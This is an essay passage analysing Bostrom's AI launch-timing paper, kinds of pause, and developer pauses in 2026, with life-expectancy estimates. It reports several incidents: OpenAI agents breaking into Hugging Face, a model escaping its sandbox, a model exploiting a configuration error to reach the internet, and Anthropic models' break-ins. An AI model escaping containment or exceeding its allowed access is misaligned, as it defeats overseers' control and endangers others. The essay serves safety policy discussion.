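Bostrom accepts that nobody can simply set the launch date. His paper distinguishes three kinds of pause, and he is most comfortable with the one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no government action, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so there is little danger that it becomes permanent.

The present lead is also short, at a few months by Bostrom's estimate, whoever holds it. If safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, three months of it would lower a 50% risk only to 48.7%. Using the lead to pause can therefore matter only if safety work goes much faster than that during the pause. Bostrom expects it will, once developers have the finished system to work with.

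A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom sees more ways for it to go wrong. Badly drafted rules could produce paperwork that crowds out safety work. An exemption for national security could push development into the military, which would reduce openness and make it more likely that somebody uses AI to seize power. He thinks a moratorium that comes from a mass movement against AI is more likely to become permanent than one that officials adopt for practical reasons. He thinks rules that permit a launch once it meets a safety standard would be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

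An international ban with proper inspections would avoid some of the military problem. But it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the ban would be very hard to end once it was no longer needed, and Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing it could gradually lead to global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. He is more favourable towards a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

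Campaigning for a pause could itself also do harm. If nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warning. A campaign could also draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify their competition. It could radicalise some of its supporters, or drive companies to unite and play down the danger. Bostrom grants that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by winning more money for safety research as a milder alternative.

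People who favour stopping have answers to several of these points. Yudkowsky and Soares would make their treaty enforceable against countries that never joined, so that development couldn't simply move there, but this would make enforcement harder. To address the difficulty of writing a safety standard, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on independent assessors to check the monthly risk cap described earlier. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to carry out competently. A cap of 1% a month also isn't strict, because three companies that each ran that risk independently would together impose about a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year.

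In public debate, the most common objection to a pause is that authoritarian states would build superintelligent AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this as one of three reasons why a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", alongside the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who finds Amodei's plan too weak, replies that America's lead over China is larger than Amodei allows and that there are ways to manage the danger. The critic also asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. This is a good question because a universal pause would remove only the first of his three reasons.

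Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his list, so it does not show whether a pause is worth attempting. Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk, progress cuts that risk by 10% a year, and somebody will launch in two years unless governments intervene. Life expectancy is then 794 years. A successful pause until the best launch date would raise it to 910. A failed pause might put a less careful developer in the lead, who would still launch in two years but at a risk of 60% instead of 40%, reducing life expectancy to 535. On these made-up figures, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of its backfiring is below about 31%. If failure merely left the original launch in place, trying would not lower life expectancy.

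### What developers did in 2026

Several pauses took place in the second half of 2026. Most followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Other training stopped for two weeks.

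After its own models' break-ins, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The training pause lasted several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its work after the incidents included the simulation and the new test described earlier.

OpenAI paused training again in September after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident to 20 September, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) says training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams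 of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched them, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to concerns among the company's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Of that autumn's decisions, this one is closest to the launch decision in the timing models, because OpenAI held back a finished system after seeing how it behaved.

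In the same month, Dario Amodei called for a general slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was now speeding up the development of its successors, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. With today's models, he argued, "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he had in mind for the time: better day-to-day operations, alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

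If "greatly" in Amodei's claim means at least halving the risk in two years, he expects safety work to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year, roughly three times the rate in the standard example. At that rate, the best wait in the life-expectancy model is two years for someone who puts today's risk at about 13%, and nearly six years for someone who puts it at 50%. Amodei's case for a year or two therefore depends on either a fairly low estimate of the risk or a belief that a longer delay is unachievable.

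In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with safety progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes new computing systems to protect the models from theft and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in research on later ones. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

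Six weeks is a long time for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, as Amodei points out, but it is a very short delay in the models. If it postponed a launch by the same six weeks, about 7 million people would die of ordinary causes during that time. If safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year, a 50% launch risk would fall by 0.6 percentage points, saving about 49 million lives on average. At a launch risk below about 7%, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. These estimates assume that no rival launches during the six weeks and that Anthropic's safety work proceeds at an ordinary pace, although the purpose of moving staff was to speed it up.

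Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the pause, because outsiders never saw the original start date and only the company decides when its safety work is good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, weeks before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. Its writer still believes that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

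The same post mentions a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, this is a real example of Bostrom's first kind of pause, although the evidence is again the company's own account. In the two-developer example, a deal to wait works only if each side can check that the other is complying. To allow such checks, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised. According to thezvi, they haven't yet given evaluators everything the promise implied.

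### Did anyone apply a risk threshold?

As reported, none of these decisions rested on a stated probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's two training pauses followed escapes, and the shelved release followed worrying behaviour. Anthropic's November delay came after it judged that its alignment and security fell short of the standard it wanted for the next generation of models. Each company resumed, or planned to resume, once it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

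That isn't necessarily a failing, because nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell 15% from 20%, and an escaped agent is better evidence that something is wrong than any survey of experts. The pauses also mainly reduced the state risk from systems that companies were already training and testing, whereas p* in the launch-date models applies to the transition risk of a single launch.

Still, waiting for incidents works only while incidents are survivable. Amodei's proposals for legislation go some way towards a rule that would apply before an incident. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and a qualified agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for them. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI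 had echoed his call for guardrails.

His proposal would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, but it is the same for a model that passed every test as for one that barely passed. The power to extend the wait matters more than the number of days, because it allows the length to depend on the evidence.

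### The timing paper in public argument

Bostrom's paper has circulated mostly on blogs and forums. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted its abstract without comment in February 2026. In the abstract, Bostrom claims that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Anyone who read only the abstract would have missed his statement near the end of the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

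Haggstrom had feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. Seven months after its release, Amodei was arguing publicly for a slower pace. He feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But his two reasons for slowing down were about how AI systems were developing and behaving, and neither involved a calculation of life expectancy.

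He also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build the technology. This criticism applies only partly to the timing models, since their odds improve with safety work. But the models make the risk depend only on the launch date, so a careful developer and a careless one who launch on the same day face the same odds. This is a serious omission for legislators, whose main power is over how companies behave.

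Bostrom suggests a more modest use for his analysis, which is to help governments judge whether the delay a policy causes to AI counts for or against it. Governments already consider measures that would slow AI as a side effect, such as restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to replace workers. They would choose most of these for other reasons.

Given the inputs, policymakers can use the models to estimate whether a policy that delays the launch would raise or lower life expectancy. Suppose that today's risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of it a year, and that a tax on data centres would delay the launch by a year without slowing safety research. If developers would otherwise launch in five years, the delay adds about 15 years to the life expectancy of people alive today. If they would otherwise launch in 15 years, the delay reduces it by about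 11 years.
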